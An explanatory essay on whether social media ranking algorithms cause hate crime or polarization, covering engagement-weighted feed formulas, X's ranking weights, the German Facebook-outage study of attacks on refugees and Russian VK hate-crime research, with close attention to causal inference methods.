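# Do social media ranking algorithms cause violence or polarization? The causal evidence and its lessons for auditing AI agents

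## What has to be shown before a ranking system can be blamed

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Early feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Facebook was already sorting posts by a hand-written formula in 2010, and Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Today every major platform relies on a ranking optimizer, a system that scores candidate posts by predicted user behaviour and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

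Critics have blamed social media ranking algorithms for hate crime, mass violence and growing hostility between political camps. They are making a causal claim that some of the harm would not have happened if the ranking had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Much of the evidence people offer for this claim is about something else, such as whether towns with more Facebook users see more attacks. Such towns could see more attacks even if the order of the posts made no difference.

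### How a feed ranker works

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, lists four steps. First, the system gathers posts shared by the user's friends, groups and followed Pages. A lightweight model then cuts these to about 500. Other models score each remaining post by predicting how the user will react to it, and the system sorts the posts by score. Finally, the system adjusts the feed to avoid showing, for example, several videos in a row. X's "For You" feed works in much the same way, but it also gathers posts from accounts the user does not follow.

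The predictions often disagree with one another. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, describe a Facebook user who is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Sorting needs a single number. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), that number is mainly a weighted sum of probabilities, and X gives the same formula in the published code for its own feed:

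$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(u,p)$$

Here $P_i(u,p)$ is the estimated chance that user $u$ will take action $i$ on post $p$ (like it, reply to it, report it), and $w_i$ is the weight on that action. Such measured activity, including clicks, shares and time spent, is usually called engagement. A machine-learned model estimates the probabilities from past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights.

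In August 2026 X's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report, according to Social Media Today. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned 2026 walkthrough of the code, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and only a very large weight lets them affect the order of posts.

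Suppose either a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's political taunt could appear at the top of one user's feed. The engagement probabilities below are invented and larger than real ones. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

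| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 for friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Stranger's political taunt | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 | 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 |

At first the taunt ranks above the photo because the user is more likely to reply to it. When the weight on replies to friends is raised to 20, the photo ranks above the taunt, as it would with any weight above 11. The posts, the user's habits and the list of followed accounts stay the same.

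X made a change of this kind in the summer of 2026. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a response), and that boosting it for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, a fourfold increase. He cited no test to support the claimed drop. The study 404 Media reported on is consistent with his account. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions of 715 American users, but people tended to reply to posts at odds with their own values, and the feed seemed to learn more from those replies than from likes. Because the study was observational,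 it cannot establish how much the reply weight contributed.

Facebook had a similar experience. The formula it introduced in 2018 gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept a high weight for comments. Narayanan thinks the 2020 change may have backfired too, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments.

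Ranking weights also change over time. By December 2026, a like on X had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, a user who reads and interprets each release of the code. A study of a ranking algorithm therefore covers only the version running at the time.

### From a weight to an attack

Several steps lie between a number in a configuration file and a fire at a refugee shelter:

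ranking → exposure → attitudes or coordination → offline act

For a ranking system to cause violence, it has to change which posts people see. Those posts then have to change what people think or feel, or help people who already agree find each other and choose a target. Finally, some of those people have to act. If any of these steps is missing, the ranking didn't cause the violence, however bad the feed looks.

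Surveys can detect a change in attitudes, but they may miss other effects of social media. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, a study of Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany, Müller and Schwarz (2019) argue that social media spreads hatred that originates elsewhere and may push a few potential perpetrators into violence. If so, attacks could rise in a town where average opinion hardly changed. They also cite research on Russia in which social media increased protest by making it easier to coordinate, which does not require anyone to change their mind.

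Ranking can also have an effect by changing what people post. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer saying that Fox News deliberately posted divisive content to draw comments, and cites research suggesting that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because incivility got attention. If ranking changes what people write, it also affects users who have switched to a chronological feed.

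### Four treatments under one name

The treatment is the thing a study varies. Studies that headlines describe as being about "social media algorithms" vary at least four different things.

| Treatment | What differs between the groups | What could explain a difference in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a platform | Whether people can use it at all | Posts, ranking, private messages, groups, or simply the time people spend there |
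| Content on the platform | Which posts or accounts remain on it | The missing posts, or the absence of the people who wrote them |
| Ranking on or off | A ranked feed or a chronological one | The order of posts, plus any posts the ranked feed adds from strangers |
| What the ranking rewards | A weight, or a bonus or penalty for one kind of post | The posts that rise and the posts that sink |

An outage cuts off access to all of Facebook, including its groups and messages as well as its ranking. If attacks fall during outages, that is evidence that the platform contributes to them, but a chronological Facebook might have spread the same hatred to the same people. Laws on illegal content target individual posts instead. Germany's 2017 law threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously unlawful posts, but it did not regulate how they ranked posts.

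Switching the ranking off usually changes both which posts users see and the order they see them in, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) confirmed from participants' feeds that X's ranked feed in 2023 both reordered posts from followed accounts and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Switching to a newest-first feed doesn't provide a neutral baseline either, because, as Narayanan points out, newest-first is itself an algorithm and also favours accounts that already have a large following.

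Switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one measures the net effect of all the terms in the weighted sum, so a null result doesn't show that each weight is harmless. The terms can work in opposite directions. A high weight on replies can raise a provocative post, while a large negative weight on reports lowers it. The net effect could therefore be close to zero even if the reply weight alone did real damage. Testing for that damage requires changing the reply weight and leaving the other weights fixed.

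### Four outcomes that can come apart

Violent outcomes need to be defined with the same care. A hate crime is an offence against people because of the group they belong to, and counts of hate crimes depend on who records them and which incidents are included. In the German data, about two-thirds of the incidents are property damage to refugee homes. Mass violence is killing or expulsion on a large scale. It often has an organization behind it, and there are too few episodes for the statistical analysis that thousands of smaller crimes allow.

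Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. It is distinct from opinions on issues. In the X experiment, switching to the ranked feed moved users' views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction, but affective polarization showed no significant change. Someone could cite part of that result to claim either that the algorithm polarizes or that it has no political effect.

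### Finding a stand-in for what did not happen

Bier's claim about ragebait compares X before the change with X after it. The drop could have come from the new weight or from a quieter month in the news. To tell which, we would need to see the same month on X with the old weight, which nobody can observe. This unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual, and a counterfactual comparison compares what happened with the best available substitute for that alternative.

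Random assignment creates a comparison group that stands in for what would have happened to users without the ranking algorithm. If a platform picks 10,000 users and gives a random half of them a chronological feed, the two halves differ at the start only by chance. If they later differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the feed.

Participants do not always use the feed a study assigns them. In the X experiment, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and a browser extension measured compliance at 89% among those who installed it. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they stuck to it. This keeps the groups comparable, because people who abandon an assigned feed may differ from people who keep it, but it usually understates the feed's effect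 on those who comply. If 85% comply in each group, then 85% of one group and 15% of the other are on the ranked feed, a difference of 70 percentage points. An intention-to-treat effect of 0.07 would then correspond to an effect of 0.10 on the people whose feed the assignment changed.

A spillover is an effect of one person's treatment on people who were not treated. For example, a user with a calmer feed may share fewer angry posts with friends in the comparison group. Such spillovers shrink the measured gap between the groups. Narayanan regards this as a basic limit on platforms' own experiments. These experiments rely on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's, but a harm to democracy affects both groups, as well as people with no account.

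Trials can also be too short. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a trial of a few weeks would have shown the opposite of the long-term effect.

When researchers cannot assign people's exposure themselves, they look for a natural experiment, which is an event that changed some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A server fault that takes Facebook down across Germany is an example, because the fault has nothing to do with refugees.

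A common way to analyse such events is difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in more exposed and less exposed places. If monthly attacks rise from 10 to 16 in towns where a new platform catches on and from 8 to 10 in towns where it does not, the estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (10 − 8) = 4 extra attacks a month. This estimate is valid only if attacks would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the platform.

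An instrument is a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment under study. A local internet failure could be an instrument for Facebook use if it affects attacks only by keeping people off Facebook. That condition may not hold, because the failure also cuts off every other website, and a would-be attacker might stay at home trying to fix the connection. Müller and Schwarz test for both possibilities.

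### Why trials measure attitudes and not attacks

No trial that assigns feeds person by person appears to have measured violence, and the main reason is arithmetic. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 commits a hate crime in a given year, and that a change to the feed would cut this by 10%. Suppose also that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the cut (80% power) at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With $p$ for the baseline rate and $d$ for the difference to detect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

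$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With $p$ = 0.00001 and $d$ = 0.000001, that comes to about 157 million people per group, or 149 million after allowing for the lower rate in the treated group. The groups have to be this large because the difference to be detected is tiny. We would expect 1,570 offenders in a control group of 157 million and about 1,413 in an equally large group with the improved feed. That difference of 157 has to be distinguished from chance variation of around 55.

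The X experiment ended with 4,965 participants after seven weeks. At the same rate, the expected number of offenders among them is about 0.007, so researchers would have to run the experiment about 150 times to expect one offender. The required sample shrinks with the square of the effect, but detecting even a halving of hate crime would require about 6 million people in each group.

Facebook has more than 2 billion users and could enroll groups that large, but to run the trial it would have to link accounts to police records, wait a year, and knowingly leave half the participants on the feed it suspected of contributing to violence. Spillovers would also remain a problem, because the victim of an attack might not be in the trial, and an attacker in the treated group may have friends in the other group.

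Researchers who study violence have therefore turned to whole populations and to events outside their control, such as outages. The German panel covers 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, with an average of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week. Attacks are so rare that a pattern is visible only because the panel is so large. The outages vary people's access to social media rather than the ranking. The trials can vary the ranking itself, but they follow a few thousand volunteers and end with a questionnaire. To conclude from both kinds of study that ranking causes attacks, one has to assume that ranking accounts for much of the effect of an outage, and that the opinions ranking shifts among volunteers are the ones that matter in the very few people who attack someone.

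## Facebook outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016, and some Germans attacked them. The economists Müller and Schwarz asked whether hostility on Facebook had made the attacks more frequent. They first posted the study online in December 2017 and published the final version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2021. Their May 2019 draft gives the equations and estimates in detail. The abstract of the final version makes a more cautious claim.

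### Measuring hostility and exposure to it

The Amadeu Antonio Foundation, which campaigns against the far right, and the refugee charity Pro Asyl recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. They counted 2,226 cases of property damage, 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 arson attacks and 11 suspected cases. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness. In Braunsbedra, three men kicked and punched a 20-year-old Syrian who had approached one of them because he thought the man needed help. In Langenhagen, someone sprayed neo-Nazi codes on a refugee home. Nearly half the entries come from the federal government's answers to parliamentary questions, and the rest from sources such as police reports and news media.

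Müller and Schwarz measured online hostility using the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. Anyone could post on the page, and the AfD was the only party without published rules against hateful comments. They counted the posts each week that contained the word "Flüchtling" (refugee). The weekly count averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. It includes posts of any tone, but they read a sample and found that the overwhelming majority agreed with the party.

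They also needed to measure each town's exposure. No survey covered Facebook use below the level of Germany's 16 states, so they looked up the profiles of the 93,806 people who had posted, commented or liked something on the AfD page, and found a place of residence for 39,632 of them. Exposure is the number of these users living in a town divided by its population, and it averages 3 per 10,000 inhabitants.

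This measure could simply pick out towns with many far-right activists. A second measure is therefore based on 21,915 users of Nutella's German Facebook page, which was one of the most popular pages in the country and had no political slant.

### The correlation before any outage

The first regression tests whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD-page users than in towns with few when posts about refugees increase across Germany. For municipality $m$ in week $w$,

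$$\frac{A_{mw}}{R_m}=\beta\,U_mP_w+\gamma\,C_mP_w+\alpha_m+\tau_w+\varepsilon_{mw}$$

Here $A$ is the number of attacks, $R$ the number of asylum seekers, $U$ the number of AfD-page users per 10,000 inhabitants and $P$ the national number of refugee posts. $C$ is other features of the town, such as its population density and AfD vote. The term $\alpha_m$ accounts for anything permanent about a town, including a long history of racist violence, and $\tau_w$ accounts for anything that changes attacks equally everywhere in a given week. The unexplained remainder is $\varepsilon$. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$, the extra rise in attacks that goes with more users and more posts together.

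The draft's estimate of $\beta$ is 0.369 after multiplying by 10,000 to make it readable, so the actual value is 0.0000369. The authors illustrate it with Bochum and Hannover, which differ by 2.86 AfD-page users per 10,000 inhabitants. A week with many refugee posts (one standard deviation above average) has about 123 more of them than a week with few (one standard deviation below). Multiplying the three numbers gives

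$$0.0000369\times 122.8\times 2.86\approx 0.013$$

The average attack rate on the same scale is 0.038, so the extra rise in the city with more AfD-page users would be about 35% of the average rate. With all 29 control variables, $\beta$ falls to 0.285 and the same calculation gives about 26%.

The correlation appears to be specific to posts about refugees. Posts about Muslims, Jews or the European Union on the AfD page did not significantly predict attacks on refugees. The correlation was also weaker in weeks when Germans were searching Google for Brexit, Donald Trump or the European football championship, presumably because other news drew attention away from refugees. It held for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations.

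These patterns don't show that the posts caused the attacks. A wave of attacks could prompt a wave of posts, or some outside event could produce both.

### Two kinds of outage

If Facebook helps turn hostility into attacks, the correlation should disappear when people cannot reach Facebook. Müller and Schwarz tested this by adding an outage indicator $O$, equal to 1 when a municipality has an outage and 0 otherwise:

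$$\begin{aligned}\frac{A_{mw}}{R_m}={}&\beta\,U_mP_w+\lambda\,O_{mw}U_mP_w+\delta_1O_{mw}+\delta_2O_{mw}P_w+\delta_3O_{mw}U_m\\&+\gamma_1C_mP_w+\gamma_2C_mO_{mw}+\alpha_m+\tau_w+\varepsilon_{mw}\end{aligned}$$

This extends difference-in-differences to three comparisons: towns with many and few AfD-page users, weeks with many and few refugee posts, and outage and normal weeks. The $\delta$ terms allow an outage to affect attacks in other ways. The link between exposure and attacks is $\beta$ in normal weeks and $\beta+\lambda$ during an outage. If an outage only removes Facebook's contribution, and Facebook accounts for the whole correlation, $\lambda$ should be about $-\beta$.

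The first set of outages was local. The data came from Heise Online, a German technology site that collects users' reports of internet failures by telephone area code. The paper excludes reports of failures shorter than 24 hours and keeps the top quarter by reports per inhabitant. This leaves 313 severe outages, each in one municipality in one week. People could still have used Facebook on their phones, but local activity on the AfD page fell during these outages.

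The second set consisted of eight nationwide outages of Facebook itself, identified from newspaper reports and checked against user complaints on a website that tracks service failures. Other websites kept working, but the outages were few, and each affected every town at once.

| | Local internet outages | National Facebook outages |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | The internet in one municipality | Facebook throughout Germany |
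| Number | 313 municipality-weeks | 8 outages |
| Average change in the attack rate | About 70% lower | About 40% lower |
| Normal link between exposure and attacks ($\beta$) | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| Change in the link during an outage ($\lambda$) | −2.037 | −0.327 |

The estimates in the table come from the 2019 draft. Both kinds of outage coincide with fewer attacks, and the Facebook estimate is close to the predicted size, since −0.327 would cancel about four-fifths of 0.398.

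A local failure cuts off the rest of the internet as well as Facebook. If that mattered, outages should have had a larger effect in places with more broadband connections or more registered websites, but there was no significant difference, and $\lambda$ barely changed. The paper offers the same result as evidence that would-be attackers were not just at home fixing the connection, because that should also have mattered more where people used the internet more. Outages might also have prevented people from reporting attacks, but the effect of outages held when the analysis included only incidents recorded by the police or parliament.

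### Are the effects too large?

The estimate for internet outages, −2.037, is more than five times the size needed to cancel the usual coefficient of 0.369. Adding the two gives −1.668, which means that during an outage the normal pattern reverses and becomes over four times as strong. Towns with many AfD-page users would then see attacks fall, relative to other towns, as refugee posts increased. Removing Facebook's influence could explain the pattern disappearing, but not reversing. Chance alone doesn't easily explain the reversal either. The reported standard error of 0.825 gives a 95% confidence interval for $\lambda$ of about −3.65 to −0.42, so even the value closest to zero is larger in magnitude than 0.369.

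Müller and Schwarz noticed that the effect was larger than the baseline. Their explanation is that the baseline only compares towns with more and less Facebook use, whereas an outage cuts users off completely, so it also removes the exposure that low-use towns normally have. The total effect of an outage could therefore be larger than the gap between the two kinds of town. But the equation has a separate term, $\delta_2$, for any extra effect of an outage that does not depend on the number of AfD-page users. If the explanation were right, this term should be negative, but in the full model it is positive, though not significantly so.

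A more likely problem is that the outage weeks contain very few attacks. At the average of 0.007 attacks per municipality per week, 313 municipality-weeks would contain about two. Even if outages made no difference, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of seeing none. A 70% reduction means about one or two fewer attacks than expected, and the regression divides that shortfall among towns with different numbers of AfD-page users and weeks with different numbers of posts.

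The draft nevertheless gives the average drop of 0.026 in the attack rate a standard error of only 0.008, which would make the drop very unlikely to be due to chance. That standard error is probably too small. The attack rate has a standard deviation of 1.006 across all municipality-weeks, so the average of 313 chosen at random would have a standard error of about $1.006/\sqrt{313}\approx 0.057$, about twice the drop. The draft's formula estimates uncertainty mainly from the variation within the outage weeks. If almost none of those weeks has an attack, they vary very little, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

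"Fanning the Flames of Hate" also reports a better test, which treats 313 randomly chosen municipality-weeks as outages, re-estimates the equation, and repeats this 500 times. The real outages gave a stronger result for $\lambda$ than 97% of the fake ones. The fake outages contain just as few attacks on average, so the test allows for the rarity of attacks. It is the best evidence in the draft that the internet result is not due to chance. However, the fake outages were scattered at random, while a real failure at an internet provider can hit several neighbouring towns in the same week. The draft also reports similar results with a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks with internet problems, but even that many would contain only about eight attacks at the average rate.

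The small number of attacks also weakens the checks on other explanations. A test of whether broadband access matters could easily miss a real effect, so its null result does little to rule out other parts of the internet as an explanation.

National Facebook outages do not have this problem, because Germany averaged about 30 incidents a week and eight weeks would normally contain about 240. But there were only eight outage weeks. The 40% figure compares them with all other weeks and doesn't use the $\tau_w$ terms, so a lull in the refugee crisis during a few of the outage weeks would look like an effect of Facebook going down. The estimate of $\lambda$ is less vulnerable to such a lull, because it compares towns within the same week. It is significant only at the 10% level with the basic controls and at the 5% level with all of them. In placebo tests that assigned fake outages to eight other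 weeks, the real result was stronger than 95% of the fake ones.

The draft includes an internet failure only if it lasted at least 24 hours, but it counts a whole week as a Facebook outage week if newspapers reported a large disruption at any time in it. If Facebook was back within a few hours, it is hard to see how the outage could have prevented 40% of that week's attacks. Both designs also compare one week with another, so an attack postponed until the following week would look the same as one that was prevented.

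Müller and Schwarz later described their result more cautiously. In the abstract of their 2018 working paper, they wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime, and they kept that wording in the 2019 draft. In the abstract of the 2021 published version, they dropped the phrase and wrote that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism" for violent crime. They also added a comparison of texts, in which right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. They see this as consistent with echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views like their own.

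Researchers have since used local Facebook outages to study how protests spread, but nobody appears to have published a formal replication of the German result. The many robustness checks come from the original paper and use the same incidents. They show that the baseline correlation holds under different ways of counting posts, users and attacks, but they cannot add more outages.

### The headlines and the critics

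The study became famous when The New York Times reported on it in August 2018. The passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Research Suggests Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany* (2018) says attacks increased by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. It also says towns with above-average Facebook use reliably had more attacks, whether rich or poor, liberal or far-right. Facebook declined to comment to the newspaper, according to Fortune (2018).

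This does not show that Facebook use raises a town's attacks by half all the time, because $\alpha_m$ in the 2019 draft's equation removes every permanent difference between towns, including any permanent effect of Facebook. The nearest figure in the draft is the 35% for Bochum and Hannover, which is an extra rise between weeks with few and many refugee posts. It is also based on users of the AfD page, a small and unusual subset of Facebook users.

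In an interview, the two researchers said they believed that Facebook had generated 10% of all anti-refugee violence in Germany during the period, according to Daily Kos. The regression alone can't give a national share, because the $\tau_w$ terms remove any effect Facebook had equally in all towns, and the size of that effect has to be assumed. If it was zero and the whole correlation is causal, multiplying the draft's $\beta$ by the average number of AfD-page users and the average number of refugee posts gives 0.009, about a quarter of the average attack rate. Different assumptions could give a much smaller share, so the 10% is best read as the researchers' judgement.

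Critics of the study included the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology analyst Ben Thompson and the blog Techdirt. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* denies in its full title that the study clearly shows Facebook leading to hate crimes.

The most obvious criticism concerned how the study measured Facebook use. If people who post on the AfD page also attack refugees, or live near those who do, the number of such users would predict attacks even if Facebook had no influence. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the study compares towns with similar levels of right-wing activity but different levels of social media activity. The draft offers some support for this. Once it accounts for AfD-page users, the AfD's vote share does not significantly predict a larger rise in attacks when refugee posts increase. But vote share is a weak proxy for the few committed extremists who might commit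 arson. The Nutella measure is a better answer, because liking a chocolate spread is a poor guide to anyone's politics, and it gave very similar results. It is a rough measure, with about five located users in the average municipality and none in more than a quarter of municipalities. Such random errors usually weaken a correlation, so they are unlikely to have created this one.

Critics also raised reverse causation, since people post about attacks after they happen. One town contributes very little to the national number of posts, and the results were similar without posts from the town whose attacks were being predicted. But a wave of attacks across several towns with many AfD supporters could still drive up posts nationally. The paper's main reply is the evidence from outages. If attacks caused posts and not the other way round, an outage should reduce posting and leave attacks unchanged.

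A related objection is that some event may have caused both the posts and the attacks. The clearest example is the mass sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which many Germans blamed on migrants. Attacks on refugees rose in the following days, and talk about refugees would have risen on any platform. The $\tau_w$ terms remove the part of the reaction that all towns share, but not a stronger reaction in towns where the far right is well organized. The authors tried to capture that stronger reaction by allowing the effect of posts to vary with neo-Nazi murders, newspaper sales, the share of people receiving social benefits, votes for each party and other features of the town.

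Some triggers of attacks are local and last only days, so neither the town terms nor the week terms remove them. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Triggers of Hate* describes research which found that hate crimes against refugees in a German county rose immediately after local press or social media reported a crime by a foreign or ethnic minority suspect. Violent crimes such as rape and murder accounted for most of the effect. *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) found that right-wing protests raise local hate crime. If outages were random and numerous enough, such events would be as common in outage weeks as in other weeks and would not bias the results. But with two expected attacks in the internet design and eight weeks in the Facebook design, a few badly timed protests or local crimes could change the estimates noticeably.

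The last objection was that Facebook is only a means of communication. People who hate refugees would otherwise find each other by telephone or in a bar, and nobody blames the telephone company. Müller and Schwarz accept that the hatred starts elsewhere and claim only that social media helps turn it into attacks. That can be true of a means of communication, since one that is faster or reaches more people than the alternatives can make attacks more frequent. The outages are relevant here because people who lost Facebook still had telephones and bars. The objection matters more for deciding what Facebook should have done differently. If the harm came from letting people talk to each other, changing the order of the feed might not have prevented it.

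### What an outage says about the feed

An outage removes all of Facebook at once, so the study can support the claim that access to Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. The Facebook outages are better evidence for this claim than the internet outages. The study does not estimate the effect of ranking separately, because there were no weeks in which Facebook stayed up with a chronological feed.

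The number of refugee posts does not measure ranking either. Müller and Schwarz explain in their appendix that the AfD's own messages appeared in the feeds of people who liked its page, but posts that ordinary users wrote on the page did not automatically appear in anyone else's feed. The weekly number includes both, so some of the posts counted may have reached only people who visited the page.

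One result in the draft might involve ranking. The link between exposure and attacks was stronger in towns where AfD-page users posted more and received more likes and comments. It was about a third stronger where likes per user were one standard deviation higher, or about 12 likes. A feed that promotes posts with high engagement could produce this pattern by showing them to more people. But a close-knit group of users who visit the page often and like each other's posts would also produce it, even if the feed were chronological.

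## Hate crime where social networks spread earlier or further

An outage lasts hours or days, so studying one reveals little about how a social network affects a town over several years. Economists have tried to measure that effect by comparing places where many people joined a network with places where few did. They found that wider use of a network led to more hate crime in Russia, but only in nationalist cities, and in the United States, but only starting with Donald Trump's first presidential campaign.

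### Using an accident of early growth

A town with many social network users may also be richer, younger or closer to a big city, and any of these could affect hate crime. Researchers therefore look for chance events that gave some towns more early users. A network becomes more useful as people's friends join, so a small early lead can still affect how many users a town has years later.

The accident then serves as an instrument. The simplest estimate divides one difference by another:

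$$\text{effect of the network}=\frac{\text{difference in hate crime linked to the head start}}{\text{difference in network use linked to the head start}}$$

Suppose cities with a head start have 2% more users and 1% more hate crime than otherwise similar cities. If the head start affects hate crime only through the network, each 1% increase in users raises hate crime by 0.5%.

Researchers can check whether the head start changed network use, but they can test only indirectly whether it is unrelated to other causes of hate crime. The estimate divides the head start's effect on hate crime by its effect on network use. When the head start is small, the denominator is small too, so a slight error in the numerator produces a large error in the estimate.

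Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used chance differences in where VK (VKontakte), a Russian network similar to Facebook, first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. VK opened to the public a month later and had 3 million users by November 2007, but its first members had already begun to draw in friends and relatives in their home cities. Cities that had sent more students to the university while Durov studied there still had more VK users in 2011.

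The instrument is the number of students each city sent to Saint Petersburg who were born within two years of Durov. Some cities always send more students there, so the analysis also controls for the number born three to seven years before or after him. It therefore compares cities by whether they happened to send unusually many students close to his age. This could easily vary by chance, since almost every city sent fewer than 40.

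Cities with 10% more students in Durov's cohort had about 1.4% more VK users, while the sizes of the older and younger cohorts made no significant difference. Enikolopov and colleagues repeated the analysis with more than 60 other universities, and the link between Durov's cohort and VK use was among the strongest. VK use in 2011 also did not predict protests from before VK existed. The instrument would be misleading only if something that changed in particular cities during those few years also affected later events there.

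### Hate crime in nationalist cities

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) used the same instrument to study hate crime in 625 Russian cities, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg as outliers. The data came from the SOVA Center, a Russian non-profit that records murders, assaults and death threats motivated by hatred. Many of the victims came from Central Asia or the Caucasus, and others belonged to left-wing or youth groups. Recorded victims in these cities fell from 291 in 2007 to 41 in 2015, while VK was growing. The study's result is compatible with this decline because it comes from comparing cities with each other.

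Bursztyn and colleagues expected VK to matter more where many people were already hostile to minorities. They measured this with the vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party that won 9.2% of the national vote in 2003, three years before VK existed. In simplified form, their equation for city $i$ is

$$\log(1+H_i)=\gamma_1V_iN_i+\gamma_2V_i+\gamma_3N_i+\gamma_4X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $H$ is the amount of hate crime from 2007 to 2015, $V$ is the logarithm of the number of VK users in 2011, $N$ is Rodina's vote share minus the average across cities, and $X$ stands for other features of the city. The effect of VK in a given city is $\gamma_2+\gamma_1N$, estimated as $0.052+10.034N$.

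In the city with the highest vote for the nationalist Rodina party, the estimate is 2.168, so a 10% rise in VK users increased hate crime by about 21.7% (95% confidence interval 4.5% to 47.4%). In the city with the lowest Rodina vote, the estimate is slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

The 21.7% figure describes an extreme case. Solving the equation for $N$ shows that the highest Rodina vote was about 21 percentage points above the average and the lowest only about 5 points below it, so most cities must have been much closer to the lowest vote than to the highest. For a city 5 points above average, the equation gives an increase of about 5.5%, and for an average city about 0.5%. Bursztyn and colleagues found no consistent, significant effect across all cities, although their data could not rule out a large one.

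The numbers of crimes are also small. In a city with the highest Rodina vote that would otherwise have had three hate crimes over the nine years, 10% more VK users would have led to about one more.

The instrument is fairly weak for this purpose. Its F-statistic, a common measure of strength, is 6.4, and economists usually want at least 10. The confidence intervals account for this weakness, which is one reason they are so wide.

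A placebo test found no increase in hate crime in nationalist cities from 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had an effect, but the records for those years are incomplete. VK might also have made SOVA more likely to learn of attacks. If so, the estimated effect should be largest in small cities with few newspapers and should have grown as VK grew. Bursztyn and colleagues instead found that the effect shrank over time and was, if anything, larger in bigger cities, though no longer statistically significant in those smaller samples.

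### How VK ordered its feed

VK's feed was probably chronological for most or all of the years from 2007 to 2015. When VK introduced a redesigned website in 2016, users had to click "Interesting at the top" to turn on a "smart feed", which VK described as a new algorithm that reordered posts using likes, comments, viewing time and other signals. It came on automatically only in the updated phone apps. VK did not say how posts were ordered before, but if it needed a new algorithm to put the most relevant posts first, the old feed presumably put the newest first.

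If so, feed ranking cannot explain the hate crime result. VK still let people form groups, send private messages and find strangers who shared their views. It also did little moderation. According to Enikolopov and colleagues, VK was reluctant to block any community, even groups with possible links to terrorism, and Durov refused a request from the Russian security service to block opposition groups. A network with a chronological feed and few restrictions may therefore be enough to increase hate crime in places where hostility is already high, although ranking could add to the effect on other platforms.

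### Attitudes people would not admit to

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether VK had made people more xenophobic. People may hide such views from an interviewer, so in the summer of 2018 the researchers ran a list experiment with 4,447 people in 124 cities. A random half saw four harmless statements, and the other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities". Everyone reported how many statements they agreed with, but not which ones. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the fifth statement.

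That share was about 38%, compared with 33% when the researchers asked the question directly. A 10% rise in VK users increased the indirectly measured share by 9.5 percentage points. The estimated increase was 21.3 points among younger people and 4.3 among older people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

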